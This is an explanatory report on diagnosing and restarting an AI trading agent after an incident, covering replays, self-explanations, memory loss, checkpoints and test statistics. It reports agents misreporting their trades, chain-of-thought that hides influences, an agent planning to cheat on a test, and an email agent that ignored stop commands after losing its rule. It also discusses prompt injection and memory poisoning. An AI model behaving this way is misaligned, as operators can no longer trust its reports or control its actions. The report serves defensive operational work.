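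A hosted model usually can't reproduce a run exactly, even at temperature zero, so the reviewer has to compare how often an outcome occurs across replays. Suppose the agent sells in 18 of 20 unchanged replays. It sells in 2 of 20 with only the price corrected, 17 with only the news made neutral, and 8 with only the instruction changed to define a failed thesis clearly. The news makes almost no difference, but the price and the instruction both do. Their effects, 16 and 10 fewer sales, add up to more than the original 18. Shah explains that this can happen when two faults cause a failure only in combination. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and the operator should correct both.

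An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it acts. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund, and issues it one step later. Shah's method reruns the decision at each step many times to find the last step at which deciding again could still have changed the outcome. If the trading agent wrote "exit today" in its plan at 9:40 and sold at 10:02, the reviewer should concentrate on what the agent had read by 9:40. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

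Replays are weakest when the agent's own trades moved the market, because recorded prices do not change when the agent places different orders in the replay. If the agent's selling pushed the price down and the fall triggered more selling, the price will still fall in a replay where the agent sells nothing.

### Why one good replay proves little

If a repaired agent behaves well in one replay, it might have done so without the repair. Let $f$ be the share of replays in which the unrepaired agent makes the bad trade. Suppose the reviewer gives the repair even odds of working, and that a working repair always passes. After one pass, the probability that it works is

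$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{one pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - f)} = \frac{1}{2 - f}$$

One pass raises the probability from 50% to 71% if the fault appears in 60% of replays, but only to 53% if it appears in 10%.

Luan and colleagues measured how unstable such reruns are, using 536 failures by multi-agent systems on web tasks, all at temperature zero. A plain rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it in only 41% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

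A run can also pass while the fault remains. In one task, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The pages it retrieved lacked the data, and its first attempt failed. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general historical patterns.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with lucky passes by adding a placebo. They restore the agent to the step in question and run it $k$ times with the proposed correction and $k$ times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

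$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{corrected}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{original})$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if run $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $k$ is 5. Thirteen frontier models tried to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated back office by replacing one action in each run. The best model gained 51 percentage points over the placebo.

Even a large gain shows only that the correction works, and Canale and Soulis caution that a correction can work without addressing the earliest cause. For example, if the trading agent double-checks the price before selling, it may keep its 400 shares even though the price feed is still broken.

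The reviewer also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. In one of Khatchadourian's data-repair experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision across all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Some of these differences are harmless, but a reviewer who compares only final decisions can miss ones that matter. In one case, the agent found a negative trade price and quarantined the record in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one.

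### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it made the trade is the quickest way to get a diagnosis, but its answer, though usually fluent, may be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, without access to the internal process behind its decision. An agent questioned after an incident can read its log and write a plausible explanation, much as another model could.

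Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence because it dates from the time of the decision, but it can leave out what mattered. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models test questions with misleading hints and studied the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 12% neither did. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 20% to 95% across models. Young searched for keywords, so the count could have missed paraphrases, and a mention does not prove that the hint decided the answer.

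Planted hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in frontier models even when no hints were planted. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than the others, but not fully.

A description can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four frontier models worked on an impossible task with a tool that was described as "clearing internal buffers" but did nothing to the task. After using it, the models rated their situation 1.17 points less unpleasant on a seven-point scale. An agent that has just read "the price feed is fixed" may likewise report that the problem is gone, whether or not it is.

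Having a second model explain the agent's actions is not a reliable remedy. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested language models as explainers for an agent that adjusted electricity generation. When the agent was plainly wrong, the models justified its action 80–95% of the time. They were older models, such as GPT-4o, and there were only 20 cases for each.

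Agents can even be wrong about what they did. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade Chinese shares in a simulation and compared the models' reports with their trading accounts. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but 25% of those reports did not match the trades in its account.

Still, the agent's explanation can save a lot of time by suggesting what to check first. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. If the trading agent blames the news item, the reviewer can replace the item and see whether the sales stop. Giving the agent facts instead of an open question also helps. *Honest Lying* (2026) uses a program to extract the failed actions from the log, then asks the agent to explain only those and not to invent its own interpretation, though the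 explanation is still a hypothesis to test.

### Knight Capital's wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis does little harm in a simulation but can be ruinous in a live market. Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, acted on a wrong diagnosis on 1 August 2012 while its system, which was conventional software, was still trading. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

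Knight's order router ran on eight servers and split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

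When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales, and lost over $460 million on them.

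The staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to fail the same way as the eighth.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open. One of the eight servers was running different code, so checking each server's output separately might have led staff to the faulty one.

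The incident needed several faults at once: the missed server, the leftover function, the reused flag and the misplaced counter. A control could still have contained it. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it.

Knight had a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC concluded that Knight's responses to past incidents had aimed only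 to keep "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight for breaching the US market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, its order routers, its capital limits and its response to incidents. The consultant reported to both Knight and the SEC's staff, and Knight had to set a date for adopting the recommendations or propose alternatives.

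### Restarting when the cause is unknown

Some would keep an agent switched off until its operator has proved what caused the incident. Knight Capital's history supports them, since acting on an unproven diagnosis made its incident worse, and an overly narrow diagnosis had left the firm exposed the year before. Without a known cause, nobody can tell whether a repair addresses it, and a week without problems after the restart may mean only that the trigger hasn't recurred.

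When the fault lies in a language model's decision, investigators may never be able to prove the cause. Canale and Soulis could restore every state exactly in their simulation, yet 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any of the 13 models. Model suppliers also struggle to identify causes. Ezell and colleagues recount that after an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". Under the strict rule of requiring proof, some agents would never trade again. That is acceptable if someone else can manage the account, but costly if the agent was also managing its stop-losses.

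The alternative is a limited restart without knowing the cause, provided the possible loss is small and tightly capped. General guidance on running AI agents puts more weight on restoring service. *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, calls for cutoffs and fallbacks that restore service within a set time. In trading, a person or a simple fixed rule can manage the positions as the fallback, so service can resume without restarting the agent.

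There is some evidence that a repair can work without a full diagnosis. Luan and colleagues intervened wherever an agent showed a visible symptom, such as repeating itself or ignoring an error, and repaired 20% of the failures with one attempt, compared with 7% for plain reruns with up to three attempts. But four-fifths of the failures remained, which is a good reason to put little money at risk after such a repair.

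The limit on losses has to hold whatever the agent does. If the operator opens a separate account with $2,000, no borrowing, no short selling and no access to other money, the agent can lose at most $2,000 unless someone adds more. A stop-loss doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the price can jump past it. A cap on order size doesn't either, because 20 orders a day at $500 each still add up to $10,000 of purchases. Limiting losses also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An agent can place an illegal order for $50, and Knight broke the rules on short selling as well as losing money.

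The limited restart is the more workable position when a model's decision remains unexplained, but only if the operator takes the strict position on controls. An engineer can find out why the risk gate passed an order by running the recorded order through a copy of the gate. If a control failed and nobody knows why, the cap on the next loss may not hold either, so the agent should stay off. It should also stay off while hostile text or a stolen key remains a plausible cause, because an attacker can repeat the attack and look for a way around the cap.

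Restarting the agent with a $2,000 cap is reasonable if the controls worked, the account reconciles, and only the model's choice remains unexplained. The operator should keep the investigation open, log every run in full, and stop the agent if the fault recurs. A few weeks without a recurrence are not enough reason to raise the cap, because a rare fault may take longer to reappear.

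## What must the agent know before it restarts?

An agent can trade badly even within a cap on losses. Apart from what it learned in training, a language model has only the information in the text that the harness sends with each request. An agent can therefore restart with sound code and a working model but wrong information about its own account. Before returning any authority, the operator has to know where that text comes from and how much of it survived the incident.

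### Where an agent keeps its state

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state into four stores. The working context is the model's current input. The session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory is what the agent has saved for later runs. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which for a trading agent includes the broker's records and the market.

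OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, stores persistent memory in plain text files. According to its *Memory overview*, a new session automatically loads a file of long-term facts, an optional file about the user, and the notes from today and yesterday. The agent has to search for anything older. Cloudflare says its own agent software similarly separates memory that is always in the model's context from a larger searchable store.

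A crash, a new session, and compaction all commonly disturb these stores. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the most text the model can process at once, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. The table is based on OpenClaw's design.

| Store | After a crash | After a summary | In a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Lost, unless the harness can rebuild it from the transcript | Older messages shrink to a summary | Empty |
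| Transcript on disk | Survives, perhaps without the last step | Survives in full | Survives, but the agent has to look for it |
| Files loaded at each start | Survive | Survive | Load again |
| Searchable notes | Survive | Survive | Survive, but the agent has to search for them |
| Broker, exchange or blockchain | Working orders can still fill | Working orders can still fill | Working orders can still fill |

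When OpenClaw's long-term file grows too big, the software leaves the file on disk intact but loads a shortened copy for the model. An operator who opens the file may therefore see a trading rule that the model never receives.

### What a summary leaves out

Summaries lose rules more readily than facts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given before a summary in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its own files to see what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Likewise, a trading agent can ask its broker how many shares it holds, but the broker can't tell it whether its operator told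 it to stay out of a stock.

The losses add up because each summary builds on the one before. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The number of missing rules varied widely by model, averaging 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found much heavier losses: only about 17% of user constraints survived. Salle and colleagues note that this study mostly tested open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting conversations off at a fixed length. Neither figure transfers directly to a trading agent, but both are reasons to assume that the agent has lost some of its rules. One remedy in the earlier study was to extract the constraints separately and keep them outside the summary, which Shah and Kathrotia report preserved most of them.

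An OpenClaw agent lost a rule this way in early 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop.

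Before OpenClaw summarizes a conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important to a file. It skips this step if the agent isn't allowed to write files. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, if an automatic summary times out, the software may remove older messages from the conversation without summarizing them. They remain in the transcript, but the model no longer receives them.

### Lobstar Wilde

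In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens nominally worth hundreds of thousands of dollars shortly after a restart. Its builder, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on OpenClaw and had access to trading protocols and a crypto wallet that Pash had funded with $50,000. Strangers created a token named after it and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online.

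Then a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters got into the transcript. The model's provider rejected every request that included it, so the session would no longer load. Pash tried compaction, which summarizes the transcript, but that also requires a request to the model and failed with the same error. The step that saves notes before compaction never ran. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

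The agent's startup files had survived, so it still had its personality and its tools. It recovered its habit of buying tokens for beggars from the old transcripts. Pash writes that within minutes it was indistinguishable from the version that had crashed. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and saw 52 million tokens in its balance. It mistook them all for the ones it had just bought and sent them to the user.

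The correct calculation is

$$\text{tokens bought} = \text{balance after} - \text{balance before}$$

The agent used only the balance afterward, which gives the right answer only if the wallet held none of the token beforehand. It had never recorded the strangers' gift in a file. Pash blames the lost session, but the agent had read old transcripts and may have been able to find the gift there. A gift may appear only once in a transcript, though, so it could be easier to miss than a habit that recurs.

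Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives figures that suggest a decimal error instead, with the agent sending about 52,439,000 tokens rather than the intended 52,439. The amounts alone don't show which mistake occurred, because $300 bought roughly a thousandth of the agent's holding, so either mistake would produce a similar number. But the agent reportedly sent its entire holding, which a misplaced decimal point would match only by chance. Pash's explanation doesn't depend on that coincidence, although it comes from the person responsible for the agent.

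Sources also disagree about the size of the loss. Pash put it at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* put it at $441,000, while Finance Magnates and ForkLog put it at about $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so large a sale. Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone had reversed the transfer.

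An agent can therefore behave as it did before a failure without having recovered what it knew. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends that mature operators check whether a recovered agent's outputs are as good as they were before the failure. Lobstar Wilde would probably have passed this check, because it behaved as usual until it needed to know where its tokens came from. A list of its holdings and their origins might have prevented the mistake, and a cap on the value of each transfer would have blocked it.

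### Restoring a checkpoint or starting clean

Many frameworks let an operator restore an agent from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state. This changes the agent's files but not the records that the broker, the clearing firm and the other party keep of each executed trade. Restoring a checkpoint is still attractive after an incident because it seems to return the agent to a time when it worked.

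In the reconciliation example above, a checkpoint from the start of the day would not include the purchase of 500 shares, so an agent restored from it might well buy them again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of duplication with a simulated bank. An agent made a payment, the software restored it to a checkpoint from just before the payment, and the agent tried again. It paid twice in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore. The bank's check for duplicates failed because the model generated a new reference number each time. The trials show how the failure works, but they can't show how often it happens, because there were few of them, they used one model, and the restore always followed a payment. Still, Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems, mostly repeated actions, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

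If the order software assigns the identifiers, as recommended earlier, it must also keep them outside the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues propose a broader remedy, which they have not yet built, that would log every irreversible action and, after a restore, compare new requests with the log. If the agent repeated an earlier payment, the software would return the recorded result without paying again. If the agent tried something different, such as paying someone else, the software would block the request until someone explicitly approved a new branch.

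Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval for a hedge, the agent uses it, and the operator then restores a checkpoint from before the hedge. The agent has the approval again and no record of having used it. In the same experiments, a server that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected all the used ones.

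The server that runs the model can also retain data from before the rollback. To save time, it stores in a KV cache the intermediate results for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which cached results from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem occurs only if the server session stays open across the rollback, so an operator who runs the model should start a new session.

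Research offers operators little help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It warns that recovery can introduce new errors, such as repeating a payment or restoring a revoked permission.

Starting clean avoids old approvals and half-finished plans, but it also discards knowledge the agent needs, as happened in Lobstar Wilde's new session. For a trading agent, restoring some of its saved material is safer than restoring all or none of it. The operator can restore strategy files and older notes from a copy made before the first bad text arrived, which may be well before the first bad order. The conversation should start empty. Information about the account, approvals and credentials should come from current records kept outside the agent.

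If hostile text may have caused the incident and nobody knows when it arrived, no checkpoint is safe. The agent should then start with an empty memory, and a person should read each old note before putting it back. AllPath's memory had 214 notes, few enough for one person to read.

### Cleaning the memory

Once someone has preserved a copy of the agent's memory as evidence, the operator can remove false and hostile text from the live version. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 trading systems, rates three of them as high risk for memory attacks because they can store hostile content, reinforce it and reuse it in later decisions. None of the 15 had a way to contain the damage after an attack succeeded.

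Deleting the original text is often not enough. Suppose that, after selling 400 shares at a false price of $5, the agent recorded a lesson that the company was collapsing. Even if the news item and the wrong price were deleted, the agent would still be less willing to buy the shares because of that lesson. The reviewer has to trace what the agent wrote after reading the bad text, including summaries and notes that combine several sources.

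Combined notes are a particular problem because they tend to lose their sources. "A forum post claims the company will default" can become "the company will default". Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which merging notes removed such qualifiers in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. They also cite evidence against adding a correction beneath an old note. When facts changed, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that removed the contradicted notes stayed accurate.

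Tracing is much easier if the software has labelled each note. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, recommends recording the source, the time and a digital fingerprint of the original text whenever an agent writes to memory. It also recommends regularly comparing the memory with blockchain records. OpenClaw keeps files marked as untrusted out of the agent's automatic memory. But it records only the latest tracked write to a file, so the bad text may have come from a different session than the one recorded.

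The agent should not clean its own memory, because it would have to read the hostile text and might obey it. Once a person has cleaned the files, the software should rebuild the search index from them. If the agent can also search old transcripts, the operator has to exclude the affected ones, or the deleted text may reappear in search results.

Any key or password the agent could read may have ended up in a note, a transcript or a tool's log. The operator should replace these credentials, including those for data services and messaging accounts, and cancel unused approvals. The first new broker key should be read-only, so the agent can look at the account but not trade.

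### Loading the account, the limits and the obligations

False information about its holdings can make an otherwise working agent lose most of its money. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran trading agents on a month of historical prices and falsified the positions the agents saw. One agent always saw a holding in a stock, so it kept selling, built up a large short position and lost 61% of its money. Another always saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because the stock went up, so an operator who watched only profit would have missed the fault.

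Before the agent restarts, a person or ordinary code should use outside records to write a short statement of the agent's situation. The example below uses the account from the reconciliation section, with invented limits and obligations.

| What to load | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Reconciled broker records | 1,300 shares at 14:00 New York time |
| Origin of holdings | Reconciliation notes | 500 came from a purchase that the agent had recorded as failed |
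| Working orders | Broker | 100 shares still for sale |
| Limits | Settings of the risk gate | No order above $500 |
| Prohibitions | Signed instruction | No purchases of this stock before 1 March |
| Obligations | Broker notices and contracts | A margin payment is due on Thursday |

The first and third rows go out of date as soon as an order fills. The agent should therefore fetch holdings and working orders from the broker before every trade, and the statement should include an expiry time for its figures. A startup file must permanently record the origin of the shares and the prohibition, because the broker can't supply them.

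OpenClaw advises that a note affecting future actions should include when it applies, when it expires, what the agent should avoid and who gave the instruction. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy". The note about the $500 limit therefore only helps the agent avoid proposing orders that the risk gate would reject.

Before the agent restarts, the operator should empty its order queue and cancel scheduled tasks and standing instructions such as "if the price falls, buy". An order that someone approved on Monday at $205 may make no sense on Thursday at $170, yet it may still be in the queue. OpenClaw deliberately preserves requests that it has accepted but not yet processed, which is useful for a personal assistant but dangerous for a trading agent. Anything still worth doing can go through approval again as a new order.

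Recent notes also need checking, because OpenClaw loads the notes from today and yesterday into a new session. If the agent wrote "Finish selling tomorrow" on the day of the incident, it could read that note the next morning and resume selling.

### Questioning the agent before it can trade

While the agent still has only a read-only key, the operator should ask it about its situation and compare the answers with a sheet prepared from outside records. For the account above, useful questions include:

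- How many shares do you hold, and how many will you hold if every working order fills? (1,300 and 1,200.)
- Where did the last 500 shares come from?
- What may you not buy, and until when?
- Which trades do you still intend to make? (None.)
- If you buy 10 more shares, how many of your shares come from that purchase? (10.)

The last question would have tested what Lobstar Wilde got wrong. The questions shouldn't contain their own answers, because almost any model will answer yes to "You know about the 500 extra shares, don't you?"

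The agent's answers vary between runs, so the operator should ask the same questions in several new sessions. The operator should also repeat them after forcing the agent to summarize its context, because summaries tend to omit prohibitions. Correct answers show only that the information reached the model, not that the model will use it when it trades.

If the agent gives a wrong answer, the operator should correct the file or tool that supplied it. Correcting the agent in conversation may fix the next answer, but the correction can be lost when the session ends.

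## Which tests show that the fault is gone?

An agent that describes its account correctly may still repeat the trade that caused the incident, so the operator runs regression tests against a simulated broker. These tests are repeated after a change to check that an old fault has not returned and that what worked before still works.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that a language model's output varies, so a test can pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed anything. The operator therefore has to decide how many times to run each test as well as what to test.

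### What the test set contains

The agent in the earlier example sold 400 shares because its notes gave the price of a $50 stock as $5. Suppose the investigators blamed a faulty price tool and a vague instruction to sell "if the thesis no longer holds". The operator has corrected both, and the risk gate now holds back any order if the price has moved more than 20% since the last close.

| Tests | Examples | Required result |
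|---|---|---|
| The incident | The recorded inputs, including the false price of $5 | No sale |
| Variations | A price of $0.50, $500 or nothing at all; another stock; another time of day | No trade based on the false price |
| Rules that must never be broken | Position limits, banned stocks, no duplicate orders | No violation in any run |
| Ordinary tasks | A genuine bankruptcy that should trigger a sale; a routine purchase | As good as before the incident |
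| Controls that failed | The recorded order sent straight to the risk gate; the kill switch | The control works every time |

The incident needs two tests. One feeds the supplier's raw data to the repaired price tool, which should return $50. The other gives the model the false $5 price anyway, because a different fault could produce a wrong price later.

Variations on the incident test catch repairs that fit only the recorded case. An instruction to double-check the price of the company in the incident would pass the original test but do nothing for the other stocks in the account. The variations should also cover old functions that depend on whatever the developer changed. Knight Capital never retested its unused Power Peg code after moving the counter that determined when that code stopped.

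Trading decisions often have no single right answer to test against. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests two methods from software testing that don't need one. A metamorphic test compares two runs whose inputs have a known relationship. For example, one run might include a two-for-one stock split, which halves the price and doubles the number of shares, so the holding is worth the same. An agent that sells only in that run has mistaken the split for a crash. A property-based test generates many random situations and checks that a rule holds in all of them, such as "holdings plus working purchases never exceed 2,000 shares".

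A tester can check for duplicate orders by having the simulated broker accept an order and withhold the confirmation. The agent should look up the order's status and not send the order again under a new identifier. The tester should then repeat the test with a restart between the order and the lookup, since a restart may erase the agent's record of sending the order.

If the tests left out ordinary tasks, an agent that never trades would pass almost all of them. An instruction to distrust sudden price falls might prevent the false sale but also stop the agent from selling when a company really collapses. If the operator has no test results from before the incident, it can get them by running the tests on the preserved copy of the old agent.

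The tests also need checking. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software for regression testing of agents. It includes mutation testing, which damages the agent on purpose and counts how many damaged versions the tests catch. The damage can be to the agent's prompt, tools, model or context. After an incident, the operator already has one damaged version, the unrepaired agent. If that agent passes the tests, they cannot show that the repair worked.

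The operator should also define a failure before seeing any results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave models 90 prompts 100 times each and counted failures under three definitions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so the comparison depends on the definition of failure. For a trading agent, the operator has to decide whether a bad order still counts as a failure if the risk gate blocks it. It makes sense to count it as a failure of the agent and a success of the gate, and to report both numbers.

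### How many clean runs are enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
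| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. The 95% refers to the test procedure, which an agent whose failure rate is $p$ or higher will pass at most one time in twenty.

Fifty clean runs are not enough to show that the fault is gone. An unrepaired agent that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of passing all 50. At 95% confidence, 50 clean runs only show that the failure rate is below about 5.8%.

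The calculation is common in other fields. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of software that turns written requirements into engineering models, found no failures in 604 cases. It put the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but this limit applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

Showing that a repair had some effect takes far fewer runs than showing that it was sufficient. The unrepaired agent in the earlier example sold its shares in 18 of 20 replays. If its true failure rate is 90%, it would produce three clean runs in a row once in a thousand tries. Three clean runs after the repair are therefore good evidence of a change, but they are also compatible with an agent that still fails 60% of the time.

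If one run in a planned series of 149 fails, the agent has not passed. An operator can plan in advance to tolerate one failure, but ruling out a 2% failure rate then takes 236 runs. Tolerating a failure makes little sense if it repeats the original incident, because the repeat shows that the repair is incomplete. Someone should look at that run before doing any more statistics.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the situation comes up. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If the price feed breaks once a month and the agent mishandles 2% of those cases, it will make a bad trade about once in four years. If the fault can occur in any decision and the agent makes 20 decisions on each of 250 trading days, even a 0.1% rate means five bad trades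 a year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that models in use often receive orders of magnitude more queries than their testers tried, so failures can first appear in use even if the tests were realistic.

Cost limits how many test runs are practical. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each, but Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15. At that price, 149 runs cost roughly $750 to $2,200, and 2,995 runs cost $15,000 to $45,000. An operator with $2,000 in the account will not pay for 2,995 runs, and would do better to rule out a 2% failure rate with 149 runs and rely on hard limits for rarer failures.

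Ordinary tasks need a different calculation, because the agent was never perfect at them. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to "pass" and "fail". Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. With the same 90% success rate over 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

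Comparing the repaired agent with the old one takes even more runs. By Bhardwaj's formula, a test needs 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Sequential testing, which checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the number. Bhardwaj reports that it cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models.

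The paper also proposes comparing how the agent worked, such as which tools it called and how many steps it took. In one experiment, this detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. The results come from one independent researcher using their own software, in shopping, customer support and coding. Some of the paper's worked examples also don't match its formulas. The idea still suits a trading agent, because a change in how often it checks a price may show up long before a bad trade does.

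### When the runs are not independent

All these figures are valid only if each run is a fresh draw from the situations the agent will face. Suppose the operator writes 10 scenarios and runs each one 30 times. If each of those 300 runs were a fresh draw, they would be enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. But if the agent always fails in some situations and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information, and the operator has effectively done 10 tests. Ten tests without a failure show only that the agent fails in fewer than about 26% of situations.

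Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that $n$ clustered runs are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeats per scenario, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 repeats and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the 300 runs give about as much information as 44 independent runs. If every run passes, the operator can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, and has to estimate it from the unrepaired agent's failures or assume the worst case, a $\rho$ of 1.

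*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on questions generated from templates and found that failures clustered on particular inputs. Failures clustered even more when the model answered several times and the majority answer counted. Voting removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, so letting a trading agent decide three times and take the majority will not help in a situation it always gets wrong. Some combinations of model and template had no failures in 100,000 runs. Even that many independent runs without a failure would not prove 99.999% reliability ("five nines"), which takes about 300,000.

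Given a fixed budget, more scenarios are usually better than more repeats. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because a supplier's servers may behave differently under different loads. Each run should start in a new session with the same memory files. Otherwise, the agent may write a note in run 1 that helps it pass run 2.

A shared cause can also defeat two safeguards together. Suppose the agent and the risk gate each miss a wrong price 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.04% of the time. If both fail exactly when the same price feed is wrong, both miss it 2% of the time, which is 50 times as often. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that limits on average failure rates are not enough when a hidden cause links the attempts.

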